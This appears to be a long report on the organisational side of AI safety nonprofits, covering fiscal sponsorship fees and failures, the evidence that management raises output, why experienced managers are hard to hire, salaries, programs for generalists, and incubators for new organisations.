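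Some firms sell a wider range of services. Musyimi writes in a 2026 job notice for Impact Ops that the firm supports about 40 nonprofits in America and Britain with finance, recruitment, new legal entities, background checks and internal systems. Its clients include organizations in global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety, which is possible because hard operations transfer easily between fields. Impact Ops also says that mixing staff who know its clients' fields with people from other professions has given better results than relying on either group alone.

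A fiscal sponsor also provides the legal entity. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) explains that a project under a tax-exempt American charity can receive tax-deductible grants without being tax-exempt itself. Some private foundations and similar donors will give only to tax-exempt charities.

In the most complete form of sponsorship, the project becomes part of the sponsor. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that the sponsor then legally owns the project's assets, owes its debts and employs its staff. This is true even if the founder raised all the money and hired everyone.

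Three sponsors that accept AI safety projects publish their fees. The last column shows what each would charge a project that raises and spends $500,000 in a year.

| Sponsor | Fee | Terms | Cost on $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Usually 5 to 10 percent of money received | Best suited to small or temporary projects | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7 percent of spending | Project spends at least $100,000 a year and recruits its own staff | $35,000 |
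| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14 percent | Sponsor can also recruit staff, arrange visas and run events | $70,000 or more |

The fees cover different services. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis offers to hold grants, pay staff, keep the books and file tax returns, but leaves recruitment and management to the project. *Special Projects* reports that by the end of 2025 Rethink Priorities had completed 16 hiring rounds and 32 successful visa applications for sponsored projects, and had recruited 42 of the 114 staff it had taken on for them. The higher fee might be good value for a founder who would otherwise spend three months on hiring, but two researchers who plan to hire nobody would be paying for services they do not use.

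A sponsor's percentage fee grows with the project's budget even if the administrative work does not. On a budget of $2 million a year, a 14 percent fee is $280,000, which might pay for two or three operations staff of the project's own. Sponsors can charge larger projects a lower rate, but growth still gives projects a reason to leave. Apollo Research began as a project at Rethink Priorities and later became independent. Apollo's COO, Chris Akin, said in a testimonial on the sponsor's own website that the arrangement had allowed Apollo to start much faster.

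Sponsors also have limited places. Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest by the end of 2025 and supported 15 projects, though many of the others may have been unsuitable or simply curious. Convergence promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call, but says it often refuses projects because it has no capacity. Sponsors therefore need competent operations staff of their own, and can run short of them.

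Sponsors also restrict what a project may do. Ashgro's *FAQs* explain that a sponsored project cannot support candidates for office and can do only limited lobbying. These limits hardly affect a team that studies the inner workings of AI models, but they could rule out much of what a political advocacy group wants to do. Legal risk can also restrict grantmaking. According to *Closing the LTFF*, many of the grants the Long-Term Future Fund had been most excited about also created the most legal risk for its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

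Projects that may not last, or that still want to test their ideas, have other options. The *Founder Toolkit* lists SparkWell, which offers nonprofit projects a home until they can become independent. A comment under *Announcing SparkWell* recommends Impact Ops instead for projects that have their own legal entity or have decided to set one up.

Researchers can also work within a university, which employs them, signs their contracts and gives them an office. In return, the university usually keeps part of each grant, and the group has to follow its rules on hiring and purchases. The *Founder Toolkit* also lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which offers operations support to research groups, especially those at universities. This support lets a group stay at its university and get help with things the university does slowly or not at all.

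Software can take over some routine work, such as tracking expenses or reminding staff about deadlines. Ashgro, for example, has a portal where project leaders can see how much money they have left without emailing anyone. AI tools can draft a job description, summarize a meeting or turn rough notes into a written process, and some researchers who have become managers use them to learn how to manage. But the employer is still responsible for a faulty contract even if an AI tool drafted it, so somebody competent has to check it.

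### When a sponsor closes

Projects that depend on a sponsor may have to move at short notice. Rethink Charity decided to end its sponsorship program in 2022, partly because other sponsors, including Effective Ventures, offered services that were at least as good. At the end of 2023, Effective Ventures began to close. Most of its projects wanted to leave, the projects disagreed about how much risk to take, and a lawsuit over one could have cost the others money.

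80,000 Hours was one of those projects, and its departure lasted from December 2023 to May 2025. It set up a nonprofit company for its staff and services and a separate charity to receive donations and own its intellectual property, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025). Most of the seven people on the two boards held senior posts at other organizations; two were COOs and one was a chief executive. New organizations therefore take up the time of experienced managers elsewhere even when they do not hire them.

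The Open Collective Foundation gave its projects less time. Strode (2024), in *Important update*, told them in late February 2024 that the foundation, which hosted more than 600 groups, would dissolve at the end of the year. According to Open Collective, projects could receive donations only until March 15 and employ staff only until June 30. They could spend their money and close, move to another sponsor, or transfer everything to another charity. Acuay and Westdijk (2024), in *An update from Open Collective Foundation’s Board of Directors*, reported that some had moved or become independent and that many had to stop work.

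Projects can also lose money when their sponsor fails. WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* describes a Philadelphia sponsor, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers, whose failure cost 24 small organizations $426,081. The sponsor had mixed their funds without tracking them properly, and used money from projects with a surplus to pay the bills of those without one. It also lost more than $84,000 when a software platform for nonprofits went bankrupt. One client, a youth employment program with a budget of about $800,000, closed permanently.

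None of these clients was an AI safety organization, and most sponsors do not fail this way. But a founder can ask a sponsor in advance whether it accounts for each project's money separately, how much notice it would give before closing, and what would happen to employees on work visas. The last question is especially important for a research team with many foreign staff, because their visas may depend on their employer.

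### Whether better management raises output

In the best-known experiment on management, *Does Management Matter?* (2013), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues offered free consulting to large weaving firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month assessing every plant, then four more months helping 14 randomly chosen plants adopt better practices. The six control plants got only the assessment. The 38 practices included recording defects, servicing machines on a schedule and tracking inventory.

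Productivity in the plants that got full help rose by 17 percent in the first year. Within three years, their owners had opened more plants. The researchers concluded that many firms had not known about the practices or had doubted they would be profitable. They also found that a shortage of managers' time kept well-run firms from expanding, partly because owners hesitated to give real authority to anyone outside the family.

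Some of the team went back in 2017. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still clearly better managed than the control plants. The most common reasons for dropping practices included managers leaving and directors not having enough time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms.

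A research nonprofit is unlikely to see the same 17 percent gain. A weaving plant makes similar cloth every day, so a manager can count defects and see at once whether a change has worked. A research team may not know for a year whether a project was worth doing. The firms also averaged about 270 employees, many more than a typical AI safety organization has. The finding about persistence seems more likely to carry over, because it did not depend on anything specific to textiles. If one operations lead introduces weekly planning and nobody else learns to run it, the practice will probably end when that person leaves.

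The closest evidence about research comes from *Herding Cats?* (McCormack, Propper and Smith, 2014), which surveyed nearly 250 departments at more than 100 British universities about their management. Departments with higher management scores did better in both research and teaching, even after accounting for resources and past performance. The strongest link was with how departments recruited, kept and promoted staff.

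This could mean that good management improves research, but successful departments may find it easier to attract good heads and pay for good administration. Unlike a new research nonprofit, most university departments are permanent and teach students. The survey gives some reason to take hiring and promotion seriously, but it provides little evidence on whether an organization of 15 needs a research manager.

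MATS has a more direct estimate on that question. Daniel Filan, the senior research manager, reported that fellows on average thought research management helped them get 18 percent more done. For a manager with six fellows, that is slightly more than the output of one extra fellow. Filan thought the figure plausible but not obviously right. Fellows were judging people who had helped them, and they could not know how much they would have done without a research manager. If the true gain were 4 percent, a manager with six fellows would add only about a quarter of one fellow's work.

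## Why experienced managers are hard to hire

AI safety organizations usually want their most senior staff to have helped run a growing organization, to know the field's arguments and to reason well about strategy. Many people have one of these qualities, but few have all three, partly because someone who spent ten years building a hospital charity or a software company had little reason to study AI safety.

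Suppose that 300 people apply to be chief operating officer. One in five has enough management experience, one in five knows the field well enough, and one in four reasons well enough. If these qualities are unrelated, three applicants have all of them:

300 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 3.

If only one in 20 of the experienced managers knows the field, the expected number falls to 0.75, and the employer may have nobody to appoint. These figures are illustrative, but they show how hundreds of applications could include only the zero to five qualified people that Kairos and Constellation reported. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek writes that employers filling senior operations posts usually choose between junior candidates who share the field's aims and senior candidates who don't.

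### From the application form to the offer

LawAI, a think tank that studies the legal problems AI raises, advertised in spring 2026 for a director of operations or chief operating officer. Its hiring process began with a form and a screening call, followed by a work test of about two hours, remote interviews and, in some cases, reference checks. It ended with a trial of one or more days. LawAI acknowledged that the process was unusually demanding, and offered pay for the trial partly so that cost would not deter applicants.

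Many application forms ask for a few short written answers. According to 80,000 Hours, experienced applicants from outside the field often get a vague rejection at this stage because they have not shown that they understand AI safety or the organization's priorities. For example, if a form asks how the organization should respond if AI progress sped up, a hospital administrator might write sensibly about budgets and staffing when the employer wanted to know which research projects should stop.

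Other outsiders don't recognize the job as one they could do. In Linnik and Ismaili's second round of 25 interviews, five people from other fields said that employers had combined several unrelated functions into one job, and four said that job descriptions used terms with no equivalent in their industry.

Screening for commitment also makes hiring harder. Five of the seven leaders and recruiters in that round described questions that mostly tested whether a candidate already belonged to the community, such as which events and programs they had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. An employer asked one recruiter to look for taste, judgment and a "unique online presence" without defining any of them.

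Work tests should be fairer to outsiders, because a good budget or hiring plan is useful whoever wrote it. In the first round of interviews, published as Linnik and Ismaili's *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026), employers who disagreed about most other things relied on work tests for operations roles. But one candidate interviewed in the second round took a test of one skill for a job whose description emphasized another. Tests that require several days in person also exclude people who cannot get a visa or take leave from their current job.

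Some candidates know more about the work than their interviewers. Eight accounts in the second round described experienced people whose interviewers were still learning to judge operations, communications or program work. Some of these interviewers were early in their careers, and some relied heavily on questions written by AI. One candidate spent weeks on applications and work tests, then found that the final interviewer had not read them.

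A long hiring process can lose suitable people even if each stage is fairly accurate. Suppose a process has four stages, and each passes 80 percent of the suitable candidates who reach it. Only 41 percent of suitable candidates get through all four. If three of the 300 applicants are suitable, there is a 21 percent chance that the employer rejects all three. If only one is suitable, the chance of rejecting that person is 59 percent. Removing a stage would keep some suitable candidates from being rejected, but it would also let more unsuitable ones through.

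### Why employers rely on referrals

Most employers in Linnik and Ismaili's first round found their generalists and operations staff through people they knew. Four said so directly, and all but one of the others implied it. A director might approach a former colleague, ask a departing employee to suggest a successor, or remember someone from a conference. The notice for a 2026 panel discussion, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, describes people getting in the same way.

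A colleague who worked with a candidate for a year has seen things that a two-hour test cannot show. This matters more for managers than for researchers, who can point to published papers. 80,000 Hours describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which recruiters want proof that a candidate makes good strategic decisions in AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to make such decisions. Written applications have also become weaker evidence now that AI tools can write them.

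Referrals reach only people whom current staff and their friends already know. The organizer of a career bootcamp was surprised to read in Linnik and Ismaili's first article that experienced people were scarce. The bootcamp had relatively many of them, including many interested in AI safety, and the organizer asked for introductions to the employers who couldn't find any. Those employers might have rejected all of these candidates, but evidently some employers had never met them.

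Reliance on personal contacts also discourages criticism of bad hiring. One newcomer kept quiet about problems in a hiring round because the employer might later serve as a reference and was in close contact with other organizations where the newcomer might apply.

### Weeks of context or years of judgment

People in AI safety use "context" to mean working knowledge of the field's arguments, organizations and priorities. They disagree about how much of it a senior manager needs before starting.

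80,000 Hours gives three reasons for requiring managers to understand AI safety and believe in the work. First, senior staff set priorities and sometimes stand in for the director. An organization that expects AI to transform the world within a few years may sensibly spend its reserves much faster than an ordinary charity would, and its chief operating officer has to understand why. Second, people tend to work better and enjoy the job more if they believe in its purpose. Third, much of the knowledge is unwritten, and busy staff hesitate to spend time teaching it. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several years' less management experience in a candidate who could clearly represent the leaders' thinking. The requirement is usually lower for well-defined work, such as setting up human resources or computer systems.

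Several employers in Linnik and Ismaili's first round took the opposite view. They thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist posts in weeks, whereas judgment about people, institutions and organizations takes years to acquire. One organization hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to manage its relations with outside institutions. The new employee learned enough in weeks and, according to the interviewee, made the organization much more efficient. Apollo Research also hired its people and operations manager, Joping Chai, from outside the field. Chai had worked at BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division.

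A former head of AI Safety ANZ, a small group in Australia and New Zealand, doubted that weeks could be enough without far more individual mentoring than anyone offers. The commenter, who admitted having little management experience, argued that an employer who hires a manager with a poor grasp of strategy has to limit how far that person can rise. An accountant might be happy to stay one, but a head of programs would probably expect promotion. Another organization might also later hire that manager for a post that needs better strategic judgment.

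The two sides may mean different things by "enough" context. A few weeks of reading and conversation might prepare a manager to follow a meeting about research priorities but not to chair it. How much context a manager needs also depends on their colleagues. LawAI's new operations head would work closely with its director and its chief of staff, who could explain the reasons for decisions. The same person would have a harder job at an organization where the founder travels constantly and nobody else can stand in.

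Employers also disagree about commitment. Some put it first, because they can teach a committed newcomer about AI safety but cannot easily make an indifferent one care. Others think that anyone who applies for an insecure job at the salaries on offer has already shown commitment, though this argument is weaker for posts that pay $300,000 a year. Interviewers can also mistake knowledge of the field's vocabulary for commitment, so they may underrate a newcomer who is very worried about AI but hasn't learned the terms.

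If context matters most, experienced outsiders should make poor decisions about priorities, and if experience matters most, insiders promoted early should run worse hiring rounds, budgets and teams. Linnik and Ismaili concluded that nobody had tested predictions like these systematically. Employers who reject everyone without context never find out how those people would have performed, and organizations are more likely to talk about their good outside appointments than their bad ones. A useful test would follow new senior staff from both backgrounds for a year or two and ask their colleagues which decisions they handled well.

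Even within research management, employers disagree about what a manager needs. One employer in the first round thought that a strong project manager would struggle without knowledge close to the research, and another thought seniority was more important. For operations staff, the participant with the most hiring experience looked for previous work at a nonprofit, where people get used to grant cycles and legal duties that commercial companies don't have.

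### Three reasons a post stays empty

A post may stay empty because suitable people don't exist, because employers fail to recognize them, or because they turn the job down. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and hiring records could help show which ones apply.

| Explanation | What hiring records would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few suitable people exist | Outside assessors agree with the rejections, and employers compete for the same few candidates | Training, or slower growth |
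| Employers don't recognize them | Outside assessors would have kept some rejected candidates, who later do well in similar jobs | Better tests, clearer advertisements, short trial contracts |
| They decline | Candidates withdraw late or refuse offers, and higher pay or remote work changes their minds | Better pay, security or location |

Zurek wrote that almost no pools of people with fieldbuilding experience existed outside AI safety, apart from community builders in effective altruism. When a commenter doubted this, she explained that such people exist, but recruiters have no obvious group to approach and can't easily search for them by job title. That is a smaller problem than having no candidates. Another commenter still found the claim astounding and cited the environmental, labor and health movements. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has about four million members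 and chapters in every state. Someone who has organized its volunteers would still have to learn about AI safety.

Linnik and Ismaili's interviews contain some evidence that employers overlook suitable people. Three organizations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. A professional with about 15 years in digital products said organizations could not think of a way to use that experience. After reading the second article, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience reported that several people in AI safety had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound, though public health agencies often have to act quickly on little information. But employers are sometimes right to distrust a résumé, since some applicants with impressive operations résumés did badly in work trials.

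Pay is the easiest part of the third explanation to check. METR offered $285,000 to $335,000 in its advertisement for a *Director of Operations*, and a wider range in its advertisement for researchers, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Kairos (2026) published pay for ten new posts in September. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation competes for some of the same people, as its advertisement for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* shows.

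| Employer | Post | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Director of operations | $285,000 to $335,000 |
| METR | Research staff | $250,000 to $450,000, or more for exceptional people |
| LawAI | Director of operations or chief operating officer | $150,000 to $280,000, or more for exceptional people |
| Kairos | Program heads and managers | $140,000 to $195,000, up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area |
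| Kairos | Generalists | $105,000 to $145,000, up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| OpenAI Foundation | Safety program officer | $220,000 to $300,000 |

These are only a few employers, and METR probably pays near the upper end, since it says its salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies. Its operations director starts at a higher salary than its lowest-paid researchers but earns much less than its highest-paid ones. The most Kairos ordinarily offers a program manager is $90,000 less than the least METR offered an operations director. So low pay might explain a refusal at one organization but not at another.

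METR's search also suggests that money alone is not always enough. METR advertised the job on August 13, 2025, and a job board still listed it on April 24, 2026. The listing may have outlasted the vacancy, but if METR was still searching, good pay and a $10,000 referral reward had not filled the job in eight months. The job was in Berkeley, which would rule out many people with families elsewhere.

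METR offers $21,000 for a referral to its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* role, more than twice its reward for the operations director. This is weak evidence against the claim that managers are harder to find than researchers, because a reward also reflects how much the employer values the hire and how many people it needs.

Experienced managers can turn down these jobs for reasons other than salary. One critic of Linnik and Ismaili's first article cited careers that depend on donors' discretion, employers who demand complete agreement with their mission, and the reputation of some of the field's more volatile figures. 80,000 Hours says that operations work gets less recognition than research and involves many mundane decisions. One expert told the organization that good program managers were much harder to find than good researchers because fewer candidates were interested.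 There are no published records of job offers, so it is not known whether refusals are common.

### What experienced entrants reported

The 18 entrants in Linnik and Ismaili's second study came from technology, policy, law, consulting, government, healthcare, communications, operations and education. They averaged 15 years of experience, and some had more than 30. Thirteen people described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt it, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships, conferences and mentoring.

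Nine did not know which parts of their experience employers wanted to see. One changed how they described their career depending on whether an organization seemed to care more about commitment or competence. Another, with a decade in product work, heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what to build.

Seven people wanted better feedback. Without it, a rejected candidate cannot tell whether to learn a new skill, explain an existing one better or give up. Seven entrants could no longer justify continuing. Five had started their own projects, for example through consultancies and new legal entities, and three more were considering it. Only three mentioned winning a transition grant or a paid fellowship, and three said they could afford the attempt but knew others who couldn't.

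Linnik and Ismaili estimated how much time applicants spend on one vacancy. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, the total is 2,000 hours, and only one of them gets the job. Even if nine in ten make almost no effort, the other 50 spend 200 hours, or five working weeks.

Seven entrants thought employers were too afraid of hiring the wrong person. Whether they are right depends on how much harm a bad appointment does. In the earlier example of an organization with 60 researchers, a new head of operations made room for eight more hires a year. Suppose the organization can either appoint a promising candidate now or search for another nine months and find someone who is certainly good. Over two years, waiting allows ten extra hires. Appointing now allows 16 if the candidate is good. If the candidate is bad, the organization loses four hires in the first six months, spends nine months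 searching again and gains six hires in the remaining nine, a net gain of two. It should appoint now if the candidate has more than a 57 percent chance of being good. If a bad appointment lost the organization 12 hires instead of four, perhaps because good staff left, the threshold would rise to 73 percent.

One interviewee recommended making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement, as large technology companies do. Another suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former American program that used one national assessment to admit graduates in any subject to paid two-year posts in federal agencies. AI safety has no single employer that could guarantee such posts, but several organizations could share an assessment.

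The study describes in detail what applicants go through, but it cannot show how many of them employers should have hired. Linnik and Ismaili did not test anyone's ability, and rejected applicants often did not know why. Most of the entrants got in touch because of the first article, which was about how hard it is to enter the field, so people who had an easy time are probably underrepresented. The study also did not separate entrants who had found work from those still looking. Linnik and Ismaili acknowledged that they had much more material from entrants than from employers.

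### Promoting researchers into management

An organization that can't find a manager often promotes one of its own staff. A researcher who has been there for two years knows the field, has colleagues' trust, and can start immediately, which spares the organization a search that might take months and still fail. This works particularly well for research managers, many of whom are former fellows, and for Amplifiers who were already spending much of their time helping others.

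When an organization promotes a researcher to manager, the effect on its research depends on whether that person supervises others. If the researcher supervises nobody, the organization loses one person's research and can usually recruit a replacement. If it promotes the senior researcher from the earlier example, who guides four juniors, those juniors need another supervisor, so the promotion eases the shortage of managers but worsens the shortage of research supervisors.

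Some researchers also make poor managers. One employer in Linnik and Ismaili's first round described operations run by people without operations experience, who approached decisions as researchers and needed others to correct their work and train them. Another described researchers who became managers out of duty and learned to lead people through outside courses and AI tools.

When an organization can't find a director and promotes a researcher instead, its shortage of managers can look like a need for researchers. It advertises for a new researcher, perhaps gets dozens of qualified applicants, and fills the post in two months. Anyone who studied its job advertisements would conclude that it needed researchers and found them easily. They would see the failed search for a director only if the organization had advertised that job.

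According to 80,000 Hours, many organizations also train junior operations staff for senior posts because they cannot find experienced people who understand their thinking. A grantmaker gave Zurek a similar reason for hiring young people as grantmakers, saying that experience does not bring agreement with the mission or the ability to act independently. Junior hires take time to develop, and they may never have seen a well-run organization of 100 people.

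New managers in AI safety typically get no training, according to Joe Hajj, who interviewed more than ten of them in the summer of 2026. He used their answers to write a curriculum and began piloting workshops on managing people. METR gives staff a budget for management coaching. Such training might add management capacity faster than another hiring search, but Hajj has not yet published results.

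### Programs for experienced people and for new generalists

Researchers can follow a fairly clear path into the field: an introductory course, technical training, one or two fellowships and a junior research post. Generalists have no comparable path. Kairos and Constellation described the usual route as running a strong university group and then hoping for a job at a fieldbuilding organization. They estimated that existing programs led to only five to ten fieldbuilding hires a year.

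Experienced professionals are mostly offered advice. Successif, High Impact Professionals, Consultants for Impact and Probably Good offer career advice, events or both, and 80,000 Hours offers individual calls and introductions. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a four-day accelerator for mid-career professionals. Short formats like these suit people with jobs and children better than a three-month fellowship does. But Zurek thought the field still lacked a way to reach large numbers of experienced people, let them build credibility and bring them to employers. It is unclear how many managers these services have placed in AI safety organizations.

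Individual cases show that experienced managers can move into AI safety, but the move can be slow. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes a career that began with ten years running a school in Abu Dhabi and continued in evaluation and consulting before leading to a full-time AI safety job. Linnik had built departments and managed finance at architecture and technology consultancies before he began a full-time transition in July 2025, with help from two of the advisory services. He was still trying to enter the field when he published his first article in 2026.

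80,000 Hours recommends part-time contracts, which several hiring managers considered underused. For example, an outsider could spend six weeks redesigning an organization's hiring process, learning about AI safety while the employer assessed their work, before either committed to a permanent job.

The largest new program specifically for generalists is the Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation ran in Berkeley from June 15 to August 28, 2026. They planned for 15 to 30 residents and took 27. Residents received $6,000 a month, housing, travel and money for projects. The program focused its recruitment on people who already organized effective altruism and AI safety groups, as one of its staff explained under *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. Residents therefore probably arrived with plenty of context, but most were probably too early in their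 careers to run operations for an organization of 60 people.

Residents spent a few weeks refining their ideas and meeting people, then carried out projects alone or in groups, with mentors from established organizations. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes these projects while they were still under way. Matt Handzel was chief of staff to the founder of a new organization, where he wrote job descriptions and approached candidates. Eliana Du was chief of staff to a team leader at Constellation and helped with a search for a chief executive. Other residents planned conferences, supported student groups or built research tools.

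Two projects addressed the problems of experienced outsiders and referrals. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organized Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event planned for September 2026, to introduce mid-career and senior professionals to organizations and possible collaborators. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a directory in which organizations share information, with consent, about their applicants and program participants. An employer could use it to find the runner-up from another organization's hiring round, but not someone who had never applied for anything in AI safety, such as a hospital administrator.

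Kairos and Constellation hope that most Generator residents who want jobs will have full-time ones at suitable organizations by August 2027, 12 months after the program ends. They have not published placement figures for Generator. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs after its programs overall, but did not say how many were generalists.

Gen Stream, a small London pilot for early-career generalists, is aimed at people at an earlier stage than Generator is, and a group may not run if too few suitable people apply. Kairos also plans workshops for mid-career people. A good junior generalist from one of these programs could take over scheduling and recruitment from a founder within months, but an organization that needs an experienced chief operating officer this year will still have to find one elsewhere.

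## What incubators do and what they have produced

Incubators help would-be founders start new organizations, while Generator and similar programs mostly prepare people to work for somebody else. Accelerators do much the same as incubators for founders who already have a team, usually over a few months that end with a pitch to investors. People in AI safety use the two terms loosely, and some programs combine both.

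### From applicant to funded organization

Incubators have to find potential founders. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in 2026, uses talent scouts and offers a bounty for successful referrals. BlueDot's *Incubator Week* pays $2,000 for each referred person it accepts. This recruitment directly eases the shortage of founders if it reaches people who would not have founded an organization anyway.

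Catalyze Impact's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, a proposal to donors, describes a group of up to 20 researchers and entrepreneurs. Researchers needed a good academic or engineering record and a research direction that a panel of outside experts found promising. Entrepreneurs needed about two years of project management experience, and preferably had already built a successful company. Catalyze forecast a medium risk of finding fewer than seven suitable researchers with promising ideas and a low risk of finding fewer than seven suitable entrepreneurs. It apparently expected good research directions to be scarcer than business experience.

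In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek warns that entry to incubators favors researchers, because founders need credibility to get in and usually earn it through research careers. Catalyze Impact's pilot fits this only partly. Catalyze later identified three organizations as promising. MATS graduates founded two of them, Luthien and Coordinal Research, while the founders of the third, Wiser Human, came from digital risk management. But Luthien received nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's donors, and Wiser Human received $15,000. The donors may have preferred founders with a research background, or they may have liked Luthien's plan to turn existing research on AI control into tools that companies can use.

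To help founders find partners, Catalyze planned to have participants work on joint assignments online for a month, then continue testing their partnerships in person. BlueDot asks applicants to bring a friend or colleague, because it thinks most people have already met the right partner. It also points out that it is much easier to propose working together for a week than starting an organization together. A good match can ease the shortage of managers as well as founders, since a researcher who manages badly may find a partner who manages well, but that partner is then unavailable to other organizations that need a manager.

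In most AI safety programs, founders bring their own idea or develop one during the program. Some organizations start with the idea instead. According to *AI safety and entrepreneurship*, Atlas Computing identifies a problem that nobody has taken responsibility for, drafts milestones, finds early funders and recruits an expert to lead the work. This helps a capable founder without an agenda more than a researcher who has had one for years.

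Incubators also help founders who lack the judgment or information to tell whether an idea is any good. In BlueDot's five-day program, founders work out how AI might cause a particular harm, build and test a way to prevent it, and call experts who may tell them they are wrong. If this stops two people from spending a year on a bad idea, the program was worthwhile even though it produced no organization.

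Founders next need money. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network* presents donors with three to six proposals a round and suggests that about $50,000 to $300,000 is enough to start a nonprofit. Donors can choose for themselves or leave the choice to independent grantmakers. Because the incubator has already vetted the founders, such a network can also save grantmakers' time, which is scarce even when there is enough money.

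Programs offer the least help after they end. Constellation finishes its program with a conversation about the organization's next steps, and a few teams may keep a connection to its Berkeley workspace. Constellation offers no fiscal sponsorship or back-office support, so an organization that needs a head of operations in its second year will have to compete with other organizations to hire one. Programs also do not relieve the shortage of research supervisors, since a mentor who comments on a founder's agenda for an hour does not supervise the founder's employees.

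### How the programs differ

Catalyze and BlueDot are nonprofits that accept founders of either nonprofits or companies. Seldon Lab is a company in San Francisco that backs other companies. Its founders are Finn Metz, who has a background in venture capital, and Esben Kran, who co-founded Apart Research. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security* advertised investments of up to $500,000 for Seldon Lab's second group.

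Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit with its own venture capital fund, looks for individual leaders in business, policy and academia and helps them start ambitious projects, according to the *Founder Toolkit*. The investment firm Fifty Years runs 5050, which helps scientists and engineers form companies and has an AI safety version. Entrepreneur First, which backs people before they have a company, runs def/acc for founders of defensive technology. The *Founder Toolkit* says def/acc is based on the view that more technology is often the best answer to technological risk. Defensive technology is a broad category, so some def/acc companies may do little to make AI safer.

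The table shows each program's most recent known terms. "Not listed" means that the toolkit's short entry gives no figure.

| Program | What it starts | Length | Money for founders | Group size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Nonprofits and companies | About 3 months | Stipend on request, introductions to donors | 11 organizations | Planned several programs a year from 2026, but no results have appeared |
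| Seldon Lab | Companies | 12 weeks | Investment of up to $500,000 | 6 teams | Second group finished in April |
| Constellation | Mostly nonprofits | 6 months | None | 3 to 6 teams | Next group starts in January 2027 |
| BlueDot | Mostly nonprofits | 5 days | Grants of up to $200,000 | 50 people across all rounds | Next round has no date yet |
| Halcyon Futures | Nonprofits and companies | Not listed | Has its own venture fund | Works with individual leaders | In the toolkit in 2026 |
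| 5050 | Companies | 12 to 14 weeks | Not listed | Not listed | In the toolkit in 2026 |
| def/acc | Companies | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | In the toolkit in 2026 |

Constellation has changed its program most. Its earlier Constellation Incubator lasted four months and admitted people at any time of year, including those who wanted to found something but did not yet know what. In April 2026 Constellation still described the incubator as providing funding and operational support. The program is now a Founders Residency, which provides neither and accepts only founders who have decided what to build. Constellation expects most of them to have funding already, and can introduce the others to funders who give $250,000 or more.

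Constellation says it chose the new design because people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, while founders with a tested plan and perhaps some money find it harder to get good staff and candid feedback. If Constellation is right, another program that helps people think of organizations to start would do little, because the difficulty is in hiring. Constellation sees many young organizations, but it also runs a workspace, which gives it some incentive to believe that founders need to be near the right people.

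### Investors and safety work

A company that takes investment has to find customers, who may not want to pay for the research its founders planned. Suppose a start-up sets out to detect AI models that deceive their developers. Its first customers might be banks that want to stop chatbots from leaking account details. The founders could spend two years serving such customers, employ 30 engineers, and never return to detecting deception.

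Seldon Lab listed this kind of drift among the most likely ways its second group could fail. Its remedies include advice on which problems to work on and how to govern the company. Seldon also helped the first group's companies become public benefit corporations, an American legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This gives founders some protection if they refuse a profitable but useless contract, though shareholders still elect the directors.

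When a commenter asked what difference Seldon had made to its first group, Kran listed first that it had blocked a "predatory investor" who he thought might have had a 40 percent chance of destroying a company's mission within two years. The percentage is a guess, but the case supports the worry about investors and shows how an experienced accelerator can help. Kran also listed changes toward business models that could earn more money. Outsiders can't tell from his answer whether those changes sustained safety work or replaced it.

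Seldon also depends on investors. It sought money for its second group by offering a future stake in Seldon itself, so investors gain if the companies it supports grow. Constellation never takes shares in the organizations it hosts. BlueDot says a nonprofit is often the better form for AI safety work, and that the incentives to do good and to expand a business rarely align. Nonprofits don't have shareholders, but they still have to satisfy donors.

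### Why Ambitious Impact stays out of AI safety

Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, has started about 50 organizations, mainly in global health and animal welfare. It researches ideas for charities, then recruits founders, matches and trains them, and helps them raise money. *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* gives the average seed grant as £100,000. People in AI safety have often asked why it doesn't do the same for their field.

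Savoie answered in the discussion under *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (2023) that Charity Entrepreneurship had turned down many offers of money for AI work and did not expect to work on AI in the future, however much money was available. None of its staff considered AI the most important cause. Their reasons varied, but he summed them up as something close to "epistemic scepticism", apparently meaning doubt that anyone can know enough about AI risks to choose good projects. The refusal is therefore not evidence that AI safety has too few founders or too little money.

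Savoie was more interested in why other incubators had produced so little when the field had money and unused talent. He referred people to the history of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which tried to start organizations concerned with the far future. *Field-specific LE (Longterm Entrepreneurship)* says the project's founders gave up because they had more useful things to do, progress was difficult, and running an incubator took a lot of knowledge. It says the project's breadth was a particular problem, and recommends incubators for single fields such as AI safety.

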